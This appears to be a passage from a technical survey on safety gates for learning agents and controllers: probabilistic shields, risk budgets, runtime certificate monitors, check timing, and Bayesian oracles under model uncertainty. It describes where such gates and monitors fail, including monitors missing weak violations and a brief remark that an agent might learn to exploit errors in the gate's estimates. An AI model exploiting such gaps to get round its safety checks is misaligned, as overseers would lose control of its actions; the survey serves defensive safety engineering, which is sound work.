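A simpler rule would permit any action whose own risk is at most $10^{-4}$. Over 10,000 actions, these allowances add up to 1, a bound that every probability satisfies. If every action uses its full allowance and the risks are independent, the probability of harm is about 63 per cent. Keeping the total at $10^{-4}$ would require limiting each action's risk to $10^{-8}$.

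Equal shares are wasteful if only a few actions are dangerous. The same total can cover 9,990 routine actions at $10^{-9}$ each and 10 dangerous ones at $9 \times 10^{-6}$ each. With equal shares, the gate would have to block all 10 dangerous actions.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) lets the policy divide such a budget as it acts. Each state carries a remaining budget. To take an action, the policy must assign a budget to every possible next state. The average of these budgets must not exceed the current one, and each must be at least the lowest risk achievable from its state, which is 1 for a harmful state. The proof above then works with the budget in place of $V$.

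Suppose the machine starts in Normal with a budget of 0.01. The policy can now choose the "rush" that the gate blocked before, if it assigns 0.05 to Degraded and 0 to Finished, because 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. But it has to be more careful if it ends up in Degraded. There, "continue" would spend the whole 0.05 on immediate harm and leave nothing for the return to Normal, where the lowest achievable risk is about 0.004. "Repair" is still possible:

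$$0.02 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.012 + 0.48 \times 0.05 = 0.05$$

If the repair succeeds, the machine returns to Normal with a budget of 0.012, more than it had at the start. The overall bound still holds because the budget is an average over all runs, and the share of the runs that finished after "rush" was reassigned to the others.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning, where a policy can cause harm while it is still learning. The shield's bound does not depend on the policy, so it also holds during training. One test used a version of Pac-Man with one ghost and limited the risk of being caught within 1,000 steps to 1 per cent. The risk calculation ignored the coins but still had more than 100,000 states. In all their tests, the shielded policies stayed within the limit throughout training and earned more reward than policies from two established methods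 for learning under a safety constraint. The shielded policies learned more slowly than unshielded ones, especially when the direct route was too dangerous.

### Shields that promise too much

Earlier shields did not keep a running total of risk. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues describe a shield that compares each action with the safest one available. It might, for example, permit an action whose risk is at most twice the lowest achievable. They acknowledge that a series of bad choices can still violate the safety requirement with high probability.

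Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show this with a three-step task. The last step always carries a 10 per cent risk. In each of the first two steps, the policy can choose an action with no risk or one with a 10 per cent risk. A single risky choice raises the total risk from 10 to 19 per cent, less than double, so the shield permits it both times. Taking both risks gives a 27.1 per cent probability of harm. With 50 such choices instead of two, the probability would be over 99 per cent.

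They also prove that no shield can both guarantee a risk limit and allow every policy that meets it. For example, a robot is sent at random into a left or a right corridor, with equal probability. In either corridor it can wait, which is safe, or drive on, which always causes harm. The limit on the total risk is 0.5. A policy that drives on in only one of the corridors, whether left or right, meets the limit, but a policy that drives on in both is certain to cause harm.

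Now the robot is in the left corridor and proposes to drive on. The gate's decision can depend only on this run, not on what the policy would have done in the right corridor. If the gate blocks the action, it interferes with a policy that meets the limit. If it permits the action, it must block driving on in the right corridor, which interferes with the other safe policy.

A certificate fixes the values in advance, for example 1 for the left corridor and 0 for the right. The budget method avoids the problem by requiring more information from the policy, which must specify how much risk to take in each corridor before the random outcome is known.

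Heck and colleagues also build shields from records of what a policy tries to do. They start with a very strict shield and add one proposed choice at a time, as long as the worst-case risk of everything permitted so far stays within the limit. The shield can learn during operation, but only between runs. If it changed during a run, it could permit the robot to keep driving in whichever corridor it enters, and the robot would always come to harm even though each version of the shield was safe.

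They tested several shields on policies that pursue reward and ignore safety. Each cell below gives the probability of harm and, after the slash, the share of proposed actions that the shield permitted:

| Task | Risk limit | Strictest shield | Fixed allowance per action | Built during operation | Built from records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 0.1 | 0 / 2% | 0 / 2% | 0.100 / 20% | 0.100 / 20% |
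| Drone delivery | 0.2 | 0 / 21% | 0.240 / 100% | 0.160 / 54% | 0.200 / 66% |
| Power management | 0.01 | 0 / 77% | 0.479 / 100% | 0.010 / 79% | 0.010 / 79% |

In these tests, the fixed allowance either blocked as much as the strictest shield or blocked nothing. In the power-management task, it let the risk reach almost 48 times the limit.

All these shields require known values for the probabilities that matter for safety. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the guarantee to models that give only a set of possible probabilities. *ProSh* (2025) learns to estimate the risk without a model, but its guarantee depends on how accurate the estimates are, and its theory covers only deterministic environments.

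### Looking a few steps ahead

If the model is too large for a certificate, the gate can calculate the risk over a short horizon at every step. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) takes this approach, so the designers don't have to analyse every state in advance.

Jansen and colleagues calculated the risks before the game started, but their Pac-Man experiments still show how much a short horizon can miss. Their shield looked ten steps ahead. During training on a small maze with one ghost, it raised the share of games won from 4 to 84 per cent. On larger mazes, the share rose from 4 to 40 per cent with two ghosts and from 1 to 7 per cent with three. With four ghosts, the policy won no games with or without the shield. Jansen and colleagues explain that three or four ghosts can encircle the player, and that looking ten steps ahead cannot prevent this for long. Every action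 may already be dangerous by the time harm comes within the horizon.

Short horizons also bring back the problem of fixed allowances. If the risk is at most $10^{-6}$ in each block of ten steps, the bound grows to $10^{-3}$ over 10,000 steps. A certificate can help here too, if the gate permits a ten-step plan only when the expected value of $V$ at the end is no higher than at the start. The proof for single actions then applies to whole plans, as long as the system completes each plan before starting another. This is useful when some steps must raise $V$ before later ones can lower it.

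### An unproved policy beside a proved fallback

The Simplex design pairs a capable but unproven policy with a simpler fallback policy that engineers have proved safe. Suppose they prove that the fallback causes harm with probability at most 1 in 100,000 from any state in a certain region. The gate permits the capable policy's action only if every possible next state is in that region. Harm can then occur only under the fallback. If the fallback keeps control once it has taken over, the total risk is at most 1 in 100,000.

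The total is higher if the fallback returns control each time the danger has passed. After 1,000 interventions, the bound rises to 1 in 100. Random noise can also make the rule unusable, because an SDE with constant noise has a small chance of leaving any bounded region, however short the time. The gate then has to limit the average of a certificate instead of the worst case.

The gate's rule needs a proof as well. ModelPlex, a feature of the prover KeYmaera X, derives the rule from the model that engineers have verified. In *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016), the example is a water tank with a controller that acts at least every $\varepsilon$ seconds. For a level $x$ and a maximum level $m$, the inflow $f$ must satisfy

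$$-1 \;\le\; f \;\le\; \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon}$$

If the tank holds 99 litres, its limit is 100, and the controller might not act again for 2 seconds, the gate permits an inflow of up to half a litre per second. Any controller that obeys this rule keeps the tank from overflowing.

ModelPlex also checks whether the environment behaves as the model predicts. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) contrasts this with earlier Simplex monitors, which only checked the controller. If the water rises faster than the inflow allows, the proof no longer applies, and the system switches to its fallback. The model may have left out a second pipe, for example. The fallback is sure to work only if there is a known limit on how far reality can depart from the model, so that the switch comes early enough.

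In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) turn such rules into machine code and prove that each step of the translation preserves safety. Their example is a robot that must stop before an obstacle. The gate permits any speed up to $v_{\max}$ if the obstacle is at least $\varepsilon v_{\max}$ away, where $\varepsilon$ is the maximum delay, and otherwise permits only a stop. With a maximum speed of half a metre per second and a delay of up to 0.2 seconds, the robot may move only if the obstacle is at least 10 centimetres away. They ran the resulting code on an ordinary commercial robot.

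Like other proofs in KeYmaera X, these guarantees do not involve probabilities.

### Monitoring a certificate during operation

Checking compliance is harder if the model involves chance. A rise in the certificate value after one action does not prove a violation, because the certificate limits only the average. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) solves this with a method based on betting.

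The monitor starts with an imaginary capital of 1. Before each step it chooses a stake $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and after the step it calculates a score $W$ from the change in the certificate. The score is never below $-1$, and its average is at most 0 if the certificate is valid. The monitor then multiplies its capital by $1 + \lambda W$. While the certificate is valid, the capital is a supermartingale, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. If the monitor raises an alarm at 20, the probability of a false alarm is therefore at most 5 per cent, however long the system runs.

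In one of their examples, a robot climbs a hill in small steps. The certificate is the robot's distance from the target, and it is valid if the robot slips backwards on at most a quarter of its steps. A slip scores 3/4 and a step forwards scores $-1/4$. With a stake of one half, a slip multiplies the capital by 1.375 and a step forwards multiplies it by 0.875. If a quarter of the steps are slips, the average factor is exactly 1. If half are slips, the capital typically grows by almost 10 per cent per step and reaches 20 after about 32 steps.

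In practice, the best stake is not known in advance, so Giacobbe and colleagues predict the next score from past ones. They found that giving more weight to scores from nearby states often helps. In a model of a heated building with an 8 per cent heating loss, this version raised the alarm in all 50 runs, after a median of 3,043 observations, while a version that weighted all past scores equally never raised it. With a 12 per cent loss, the median delay fell to 732 observations.

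The monitor often misses weak violations. When the controller's output was reduced by 5 per cent, the certificate's condition failed at every step, but each version of the monitor raised the alarm in fewer than half of the runs. At 20 per cent, all versions detected the violation in every run. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the certificate is valid, and even a correct alarm may come after the harm. The paper leaves what the system should do after an alarm to later work.

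### How gates fail

Sometimes no action passes the check. In a finite model, engineers can rule this out in advance by proving that every state has at least one action that satisfies the inequality. Jansen and colleagues point out that a fixed limit on the risk of each action does not ensure that any action will pass. Their shield always permits the safest action, whatever its risk, which is one reason it cannot guarantee a bound on the total risk.

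For the dribbled ball, Xia and Cosner confirmed that an acceptable kick exists wherever the ball comes to rest at least 1.09 metres from an obstacle. Their filter also blocks kicks that could leave the ball within 1.2 metres of an obstacle, so the ball always stops where the check applies. In the tests, the ball came to rest 1,174 times, and an acceptable kick existed every time. A robot on a factory floor can usually stop safely as a last resort, but an aircraft in flight cannot.

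A gate can also be so cautious that the system is useless. In the slippery corridor, the strictest shield permitted only 2 per cent of the proposed actions, although the operator had accepted a risk of 0.1. The inequality with a fixed $V$ has a similar weakness, because later actions cannot use the risk that earlier actions left unused. A budget carries that risk forward. Jansen and colleagues instead loosen the shield when the policy stops making progress. A gate with a proved bound could do this only if the extra risk were deducted from the total allowed.

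The most serious failure is a wrong estimate of the state. If the gate mistakes Normal for Degraded, it compares the expected certificate value with 0.06 instead of 0.006 and may permit actions that are ten times too dangerous. Suppose such errors let the expected value rise by at most $\eta$ per action on average. The proof then gives

$$\Pr[\text{harm by step } T] \;\le\; V(s_0) + T\eta$$

Even with $\eta = 10^{-6}$, 10,000 actions add 0.01 to the bound, which is more than the machine's original 0.006.

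The gate can allow for this by checking the inequality in every state compatible with the sensor readings. The original bound then holds as long as the true state is always among them, but the gate blocks more actions. ACAS X instead weights the values in its table by how likely each state is, which is less cautious but doesn't guarantee the bound. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) uses noisy sensor readings to make dangerous actions less likely instead of forbidding them. For systems without randomness, *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to cases where the sensors reveal only part of the state.

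## How fast a check must run to gate an action

The proof for a shield assumes that the gate reads the state, checks the inequality and applies the action in the same instant. In practice each step takes time, and a vehicle keeps moving meanwhile. Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering* that an action can pass the check and still be unsafe by the time it takes effect.

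### The time budget

If a system decides every $\Delta$ seconds and does its tasks one after another, the check must finish within

$$T_{\text{check}} \;\le\; \Delta - T_{\text{sensing}} - T_{\text{estimation}} - T_{\text{communication}} - T_{\text{actuation}}$$

Suppose a car chooses an action every 20 milliseconds. If it needs 5 milliseconds to read its sensors, 5 to estimate its state, 2 to send messages and 3 for the brakes to respond, 5 milliseconds remain for the check.

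Even the slowest check has to finish before the action is due. At 50 decisions a second, each check has at most 20 milliseconds. A check that normally takes 3 milliseconds but takes 30 once in a thousand times still averages about 3, yet it misses the deadline about every 20 seconds.

The interval $\Delta$ varies widely. *Extracting exact Lie derivatives without backpropagation* (Kamaldar, 2026) simulates a car that corrects its steering and acceleration every 20 milliseconds to stay in its lane. ACAS X updates its advice to pilots about once a second, and the control centre of a power grid typically sends generators new targets every few seconds. A software agent often has no fixed interval, because the gate can hold a command to a file or database while checking it. The check must still finish before anyone else changes that file or database.

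The computer may not be the slowest part of a check. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) flew eight drones outdoors, each with a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer. Every half second, each drone calculated a box around all the positions it could reach in the next 4 seconds, broadcast it by radio and compared it with the boxes it received. If two boxes overlapped, the drone braked and hovered. When the ground station ordered all eight drones to fly to the same point, they stopped without colliding.

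For $N$ drones, the half second must cover one box calculation and $N-1$ comparisons. Phillips and colleagues calculate from the slowest times in their first flights that the processor could handle 3,968 drones. But in later flights a single comparison took up to 0.7 milliseconds, which lowers the limit to about 630. The radio is a much tighter constraint, so a faster processor would hardly help. Messages took 0.3 to 0.6 seconds on average and 2.8 seconds at worst, and only about 60 per cent arrived.

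### What can happen before the action takes effect

A car at 20 metres per second moves 1 metre during a 50-millisecond check. The gate therefore has to consider every state the car could be in when the action takes effect. Let $D$ be the total delay from measurement to effect, $v$ the greatest speed towards the danger and $\sigma$ the noise strength. The distance $m$ to the nearest state where the next action might be unsafe must satisfy

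$$m \;\ge\; v\,D + z\,\sigma\sqrt{D}$$

The number $z$ sets how much noise the margin allows for. With $\sigma = 0.2$ and $z = 6$, the margin allows 1 metre for the drift and 27 centimetres for the noise. The noise rarely exceeds its 27 centimetres, as with the corridor robot's margin between samples. Here the probability is about 2 in a billion per delay.

Even that risk is too high for a long trip. At 20 decisions a second, an hour contains 72,000 delays, and their risks add up to about 140 in a million. Raising $z$ to 6.5 requires only another 2 centimetres and lowers the total to about 6 in a million.

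Shortening the delay reduces the drift faster than it reduces the noise. With a delay of half a millisecond, the car drifts only 1 centimetre, but the margin for noise must still be almost 3 centimetres.

The car may also speed up during the delay. If it can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If it accelerates at 3 metres per second squared during the 50 milliseconds before the brakes respond, it needs 41.6 metres, so the delay adds 1.6 metres instead of the 1 metre it would add at constant speed.

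*Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* (Liu, Jafarpour and Chen, 2025) extends this kind of margin to multidimensional nonlinear systems. The method calculates a tube around the noise-free path that contains the actual path with probability at least $1-\delta$, then shrinks the safe region by the tube's radius. If the noise-free path stays in the smaller region, the system stays in the original one with at least that probability. The radius grows only logarithmically with $1/\delta$, so a very small $\delta$ requires a moderately wider tube.

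A gate that uses a certificate can include the delay in its inequality. Let $u$ be the action already under way and $a$ the proposed action, which takes over after $D$ seconds and runs for $\Delta$ seconds, where $D$ is at most $\Delta$. The gate permits $a$ only if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(x_{t+D+\Delta}) \mid x_t, u, a\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[V(x_{t+D}) \mid x_t, u\big]$$

The right-hand side is the expected value of $V$ when $a$ takes over, and the left-hand side is its expected value when $a$ ends. At the next decision, the gate uses newer data to predict $V$ again for the moment $a$ ends, and on average the new prediction equals the old one. The shield's proof therefore applies to the predictions, so the probability of harm is at most the first prediction, $\mathbb{E}[V(x_D)]$. This requires the gate to make a second prediction for each decision.

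Ogri and colleagues derive a condition for disturbances with a known maximum rather than random noise. Suppose the safety margin of any action shrinks by at most 0.2 per second, and a calculation takes up to half a second. A new action's margin can shrink by up to 0.1 before the action takes effect, and by up to another 0.1 while the gate calculates the next one. The margin must therefore start above 0.2 for the action to remain safe. If some safe state has no action with that much margin, the condition fails and the operator needs a faster computer.

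Delays also vary. *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (2025) describes shields that guarantee safety under the worst possible delay. Ogri and colleagues keep the delay constant by storing an early result and applying it only when the full computing time has passed.

### How long the checks take

Kamaldar measured a safety filter on an ESP32-S3, a 240-megahertz microcontroller. The filter evaluates a small neural barrier function and its derivatives, then finds the permitted action closest to the proposed one. For the lane-keeping car, the slowest of 1,000 runs took 0.105 milliseconds with code designed to save memory, about half a per cent of the 20-millisecond interval. The slowest run for an inverted pendulum, whose filter also needs second derivatives, took 0.52 milliseconds. That would take about half of each cycle in a controller that acts 1,000 times a second.

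The network takes almost all of that time. The car's equations and the search for the closest action add only about a microsecond. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) shows why such a search can be fast and predictable. With one safety constraint, $n$ control inputs and a limit on each input, the paper's algorithm finds the exact answer after at most $2n$ events. A general-purpose solver has no such maximum, because it repeats its steps until its answer converges.

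Noise can make the check much slower. A single evaluation of the car's network without derivatives should take roughly 25 microseconds, so averaging over 1,000 possible next states would take about 25 milliseconds, which is longer than the interval between decisions. An SDE model avoids this average because computing the generator requires derivatives at only one point. But the generator describes a single moment, and the action continues until the next decision. For motion without noise, *Time-Invariant Control Barrier Functions for Bounded STL Safety* (2026) accounts for the time between decisions by adding a margin proportional to the interval.

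The following table compares several checks. The last column gives the fastest of the settings above that each one suits.

| Check | Time | Source | Fast enough for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a stored verdict | under 1 microsecond | estimate | lane keeping |
| Sum over 100 successor states | about 1 microsecond | estimate | lane keeping |
| Closest permitted action, microcontroller | about 1 microsecond | Kamaldar | lane keeping |
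| Neural barrier function with derivatives, microcontroller | 0.05 to 0.5 milliseconds | Kamaldar | lane keeping |
| Box of reachable positions, Raspberry Pi 4 | 5 milliseconds | Phillips and colleagues | lane keeping, barely |
| Bounds on 100 small regions, old graphics card | 70 milliseconds | speed measured by Vertovec and colleagues | drones |
| Short Lean proof, libraries already loaded | 0.2 seconds | Ganguly and colleagues | drones |
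| SMT solvers, polynomial certificate | 1.7 seconds on average | Cao and colleagues | power grid |
| Certificate for an MDP with 100,000 states, 2.1-gigahertz server | a few seconds | Chatterjee and colleagues | software agent |
| Search for a new certificate | minutes to hours | Cao and colleagues, Kong and colleagues | none |

None of these times is a proven maximum. Kamaldar reports the slowest run in a sample, and an untested state could take longer. Proving a maximum requires analyzing the program and the processor, which is easier if the program reserves all its memory in advance. Reserving memory also saves time. One version of the car's calculation took 48 microseconds with reserved memory and 144 when it requested memory during each run.

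Some checks have running times that vary too much for a short deadline. *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* (Teuwen, Schuurmans and Patrinos, 2025) describes a filter for systems with noise. The filter has to choose a side on which to pass each obstacle. Five four-sided obstacles give 1,024 combinations, each a small optimisation problem. The program tries the most promising combinations first, so it usually solves only a few problems, but in the worst case it has to solve them all.

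The computation needed to find exactly which states allow a system to avoid harm grows even faster. The usual method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, is often impractical during operation for systems with more than five state variables, according to *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (2026). Looser bounds take much less computation. In *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning*, Gould, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use interval arithmetic to bound the reachable states while a model racing car drives. This reduced safety violations by over 99 per cent in simulation, and the physical model car did not crash.

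### When the check is late

If the check returns no verdict by the deadline, the gate must block the action and switch to the fallback policy. The system will have moved by then, so the fallback must already have been proved safe from every state the system could be in at the switch.

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) describes a planner that lets a car adopt a new plan only if a safe fallback will still exist at the next step, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. If the planner finds no such plan, the car follows the fallback it fixed one step earlier. A car that starts with a safe fallback therefore always has one. The car can also use the old fallback if the planner times out, since that fallback needs no further calculation.

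A calculation that improves in stages can stop at the deadline and still give a sound answer. The drones' software first computes a rough box that contains every position the motion model allows, then tightens it by repeatedly halving the time step. The rough box can cause false alarms. In one example, the boxes of two drones overlapped after 1 millisecond of computing but were clearly separate after 50.

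The program must also finish by its deadline. Phillips and colleagues set a limit of 5 milliseconds, but the slowest runs took 15 or 16 because the software started another round whenever time was left, and each round took about twice as long as the one before. The software now predicts how long the next round will take and skips it if it will not fit, which reduced the slowest time to 5.3 milliseconds.

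Lost messages are harder to deal with. If each message is lost independently with probability 0.4, a drone that brakes whenever it misses a message from any of its seven neighbours can keep flying in fewer than 3 per cent of the half-second periods. It could use older boxes instead, since each covers 4 seconds. But each box assumes that the neighbour holds its course, so an old box may be wrong if the neighbour has since turned.

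Frequent fallbacks also use up the risk budget. If each handover to the fallback carries a risk of up to 1 in 100,000, a total limit of 1 in 10,000 allows ten handovers on average. A car that makes 72,000 decisions in an hour under that limit can therefore be late on at most one check in 7,200. Late checks are likely to cluster in crowded scenes, where the search takes longest and sudden braking may cause a collision from behind.

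### Ways to gain time

A gate that approves whole plans instead of single actions can check the next plan while the system carries out the current one. The proof must then allow for more noise, which is typically about nine times as large over 4 seconds as over 50 milliseconds.

A system can also do much of the work in advance. If 20 yes-or-no facts describe a software agent's situation, as in Baheri and Wei's approach, and the agent has 100 possible tool calls, a table with a one-bit verdict for each combination needs only 13 megabytes. If the states are continuous, the table must divide them into cells that leave no gaps, and each verdict must hold throughout its cell. Engineers can instead derive a formula for the safe action, but *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (2025) notes that such formulas generally require a model with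 a special structure.

Reusing earlier results can also save work. Suppose a drone has computed the states it could be in at each moment of the next 4 seconds. If, half a second later, its measured state, with any measurement error, lies within the set predicted for that moment, the rest of the prediction still holds for the same plan, and the software only has to extend it by half a second.

The gate may not need to recalculate at every step either. Ogri and colleagues recalculate only when the safety margin is small or the current action differs too much from the policy's proposed action. In a simulation of a spacecraft's approach, this took fewer calculations than checking at regular intervals. The proof must show that the margin cannot run out before the new action arrives.

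Parallel processors help most when the tasks are independent. In *SanDRA* (2025), a language model proposes actions for a car. The program checks them in order until one passes, and in parallel it computes a manoeuvre that brings the car to a state where it can stay safe indefinitely. Several processors could also check all the proposals at once, since each result is valid on its own. If they split a single check into parts, the gate must confirm that every part has finished and that all parts used the same measurement.

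If the check is still too slow, the system can slow down. A car that slows from its full speed of 20 metres per second to 10 takes 100 milliseconds to cover a metre instead of 50. With the same brakes, it can also stop in 10 metres instead of 40.

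## What the bound says when the model is uncertain or wrong

A perfect checker can confirm that the corridor robot is safe in its model, but not that bumps in the real floor act like Brownian motion with a strength of 0.1. If they don't, the proof is still valid, but the robot may be much more dangerous than the bound indicates.

### How model errors add up

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple estimate for a policy that provably meets its specification for $n$ steps. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, the policy meets the specification in the real world with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$ and 1,000 steps, the chance that the model fails at some point is up to

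$$1 - (1 - 10^{-4})^{1000} \approx 0.095$$

If the proof bounds the probability of harm at $10^{-4}$, the bound for the real world is therefore about 9.5 per cent. The proved risk makes up only a thousandth of that, so a tighter proof would hardly lower the total. To reduce the contribution from model error to $10^{-4}$ as well, $\epsilon$ would have to be about $10^{-7}$.

Many model failures are harmless, so the true risk may be far below 9.5 per cent, but it can also be that high. For example, if the model leaves out a hazard that occurs with probability $10^{-4}$ at each step, the true risk is 9.5 per cent even though the model's risk is 0.

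The same formula covers models whose probabilities are slightly off. If the true probability of each set of next states differs from the model's by at most $\epsilon$, we can pair each run of the model with a run of the real system so that the two separate with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step. Reinforcement learning researchers call such results *simulation lemmas*. The classic version in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) averages the error over the states and actions that the policy encounters in the model, so errors in rarely visited states contribute little to the bound. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) shows that the classic proof overestimates how errors compound, and gives the tightest possible bound. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further progress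 must come from training better models.

### Putting the ignorance inside the proof

An engineer who knows only a range for some quantity can try to prove the bound for the whole range. For transition probabilities, this leads to interval MDPs. In the machine with the states Normal and Degraded, suppose "continue" causes harm with a probability between 0.04 and 0.06 instead of exactly 0.05. The old certificate, with 0.006 for Normal and 0.06 for Degraded, fails at the upper end of the range. A certificate with 0.007 and 0.07 passes:

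$$0.06 + 0.94 \times 0.007 = 0.0666 \le 0.07$$

The risk from Normal is therefore at most 0.007, even if the unknown probability changes from step to step.

A certificate for continuous motion can also cover a range of parameter values. For the corridor robot, the certificate $e^{50x^2}$ gives a bound of $3.1 \times 10^{-5}$ at a noise strength of 0.12. The generator applied to this function increases with noise, so the bound also holds for every lower strength. If the steering may also be up to 20 per cent weaker than the model assumes, the bound rises to $2.0 \times 10^{-4}$, and the certificate no longer proves that the risk is below one in ten thousand.

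Sometimes the engineer knows the mean and standard deviation of the noise but not the shape of its distribution. Normally distributed noise is more than six standard deviations from its mean with a probability of about 2 in a billion. Without knowing the shape, the best possible bound on this probability is 1 in 36, from Chebyshev's inequality. A certificate such as $x^2$ still works, because its expected next value depends only on the mean and variance of the noise. But $x^2$ gave a very loose bound for the robot, and the expected value of a steep certificate depends heavily on rare, large disturbances.

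### One certificate for every value of a parameter

Some unknowns stay fixed, such as the weight of the robot's load during one trip. With intervals, the proof must allow the weight to change at every step, which makes the bound looser than necessary. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) instead adds the unknown value $u$ to the state, as a coordinate that never changes. The certificate becomes a function $V(s,u)$ whose inequalities must hold for every state $s$ and parameter value $u$. Existing certificate theorems then apply directly.

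They tested this on a random walk that starts between 2 and 3 and should reach 90. At each step,

$$s' = s + a + u_1 + u_2 w$$

where the controller chooses $a$ between 0 and 0.6, and $w$ is random noise between $-0.75$ and 0.25. The parameters $u_1$ and $u_2$ are unknown numbers between $-1$ and 1. If the position falls below 0, the walk stops there.

The software divides the possible parameter values into boxes. For each box, it tries to prove either that some controller reaches the target with probability at least 0.9, or that every controller fails with probability at least 0.1. If it can prove neither, it halves the box and tries again. With the SMT solver MathSAT5, it settled 85 per cent of the parameter range in under two and a half minutes for each of three versions of the walk. When the goal was 87.5 per cent, one version exceeded the 15-minute limit. With Z3, two versions exceeded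 the limit even at 80 per cent.

These are small problems with one state variable, and a success probability of 0.9 leaves a failure risk of one in ten, far above one in ten thousand. The controller may also depend on the unknown parameters, which a real robot would have to measure first. This doesn't matter in one of the paper's examples, because the controller always chooses 0.6.

Another example in the paper shows why certificates need a checker. The certificate $V = 0.011s - u_1 - 0.00002$ is meant to prove that, if $u_2 = 1$ and $u_1$ is between $-0.25$ and $-0.125$, every controller always stays at or below 90 with probability at least 0.1. But with $a = 0.6$ and $u_1 = -0.125$, the position rises by 0.225 per step on average, so the expected value of $V$ rises and the certificate is invalid. The claim is also false, since this controller goes above 90 with probability greater than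 0.999999. The cause may be a misprint, but a checker would have rejected the certificate either way.

### Many theories and a cautious choice

Parameters help only if the engineer knows the form of the model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) starts from a list of complete theories about the world. Each theory has a *prior*, its weight before any evidence. Observations update the prior to a *posterior*, which is higher for theories that predicted the observations well.

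Suppose a robot's gate has three theories about the floor, with equal priors, and the evidence so far gives these posteriors:

| Theory | Posterior | Predicted risk of the proposed action |
|---|---|---|
| Dry floor | 0.900 | $10^{-6}$ |
| Worn floor | 0.095 | $10^{-4}$ |
| Oily floor | 0.005 | $10^{-2}$ |

The weighted average of the risks is about $6 \times 10^{-5}$, below a threshold of $10^{-4}$. But if the floor is oily, the true risk is 100 times the threshold.

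Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by posterior and keep each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of itself and all theories ranked above it. The bound is the highest risk predicted by any remaining theory. With $\alpha = 0.001$, all three theories remain and the bound is $10^{-2}$, so the gate blocks the action. If more evidence lowers the posterior of the oily-floor theory below 0.001, that theory drops out and the bound falls to $10^{-4}$.

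The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality. Let $W$ be 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory. Bengio and colleagues show that $W$ is a supermartingale, so the probability that it ever grows by a factor of $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior of the true theory therefore never falls below $\delta$ times its prior. If $\alpha$ is below this level, the true theory always remains on the list, and the bound holds for every decision the gate makes. The observations don't have to be independent. For independent observations, they also prove that a simpler rule eventually works, but they don't show how many observations this takes.

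This guarantee assumes that the true theory is on the list with a positive prior and that the gate computes the posteriors exactly, and both assumptions are hard to satisfy. A small threshold also requires a very small $\alpha$. The bound may be wrong with probability $\delta$, so to keep the total risk of a decision below $10^{-4}$, $\delta$ must be below $10^{-4}$ too. If the prior of the true theory is $2^{-100}$, which is reasonable for a theory that takes 100 bits to write down, $\alpha$ must be below $10^{-34}$. A theory that predicts disaster then stays on the list until the evidence against it is overwhelming, and the gate may block almost everything until then.

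Bengio and colleagues observed this trade-off in a simulated slot machine that has ten arms and explodes if a reward is too high. The gate had 1,024 theories with equal priors, and each game lasted up to 25 rounds. With $\alpha$ close to 0, the gate blocked almost every action. With $\alpha$ close to 1, explosions were frequent, and the gate usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50 per cent chance of causing one. Even a gate that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was 0.1 per action, because the bound covers a single decision and 25 actions at that limit together carry a 93 per cent risk. A long run therefore still needs a limit on total risk.

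Bengio and colleagues leave open how to compute the posteriors for realistic theories, how to find the most cautious theory quickly, and how to correct for errors if a neural network estimates both. An agent might learn to exploit such errors. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI" as the gate. It also points out that if the proposed situation has a probability of practically zero, the risk given that situation is undefined, so the gate should refuse to assess it.

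*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) limits the increase in risk compared with doing nothing. Its gate withholds an answer that would raise the *log-odds* of harm, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, by a set amount or more. A second limit applies to the whole run, to address the problem of many small risks adding up. But a limit of 2.3 allows the risk to rise from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$, or from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent, so the limit gives an absolute bound only if the risk of doing nothing is known.

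### Testing the model during operation

Observations can also show that a model is wrong. Ammann wants ARIA's tools to compare incoming observations with the model and report anomalies that may affect safety. This is a broader test than monitoring a certificate, because a model can be wrong even when the certificate's inequality still holds.

The speed of such a test depends on how different the predictions are. Bengio and colleagues note that each independent observation raises the logarithm of the odds in favour of the true theory by an average of

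$$D = \sum_z P_{\text{true}}(z)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{true}}(z)}{P_{\text{model}}(z)}$$

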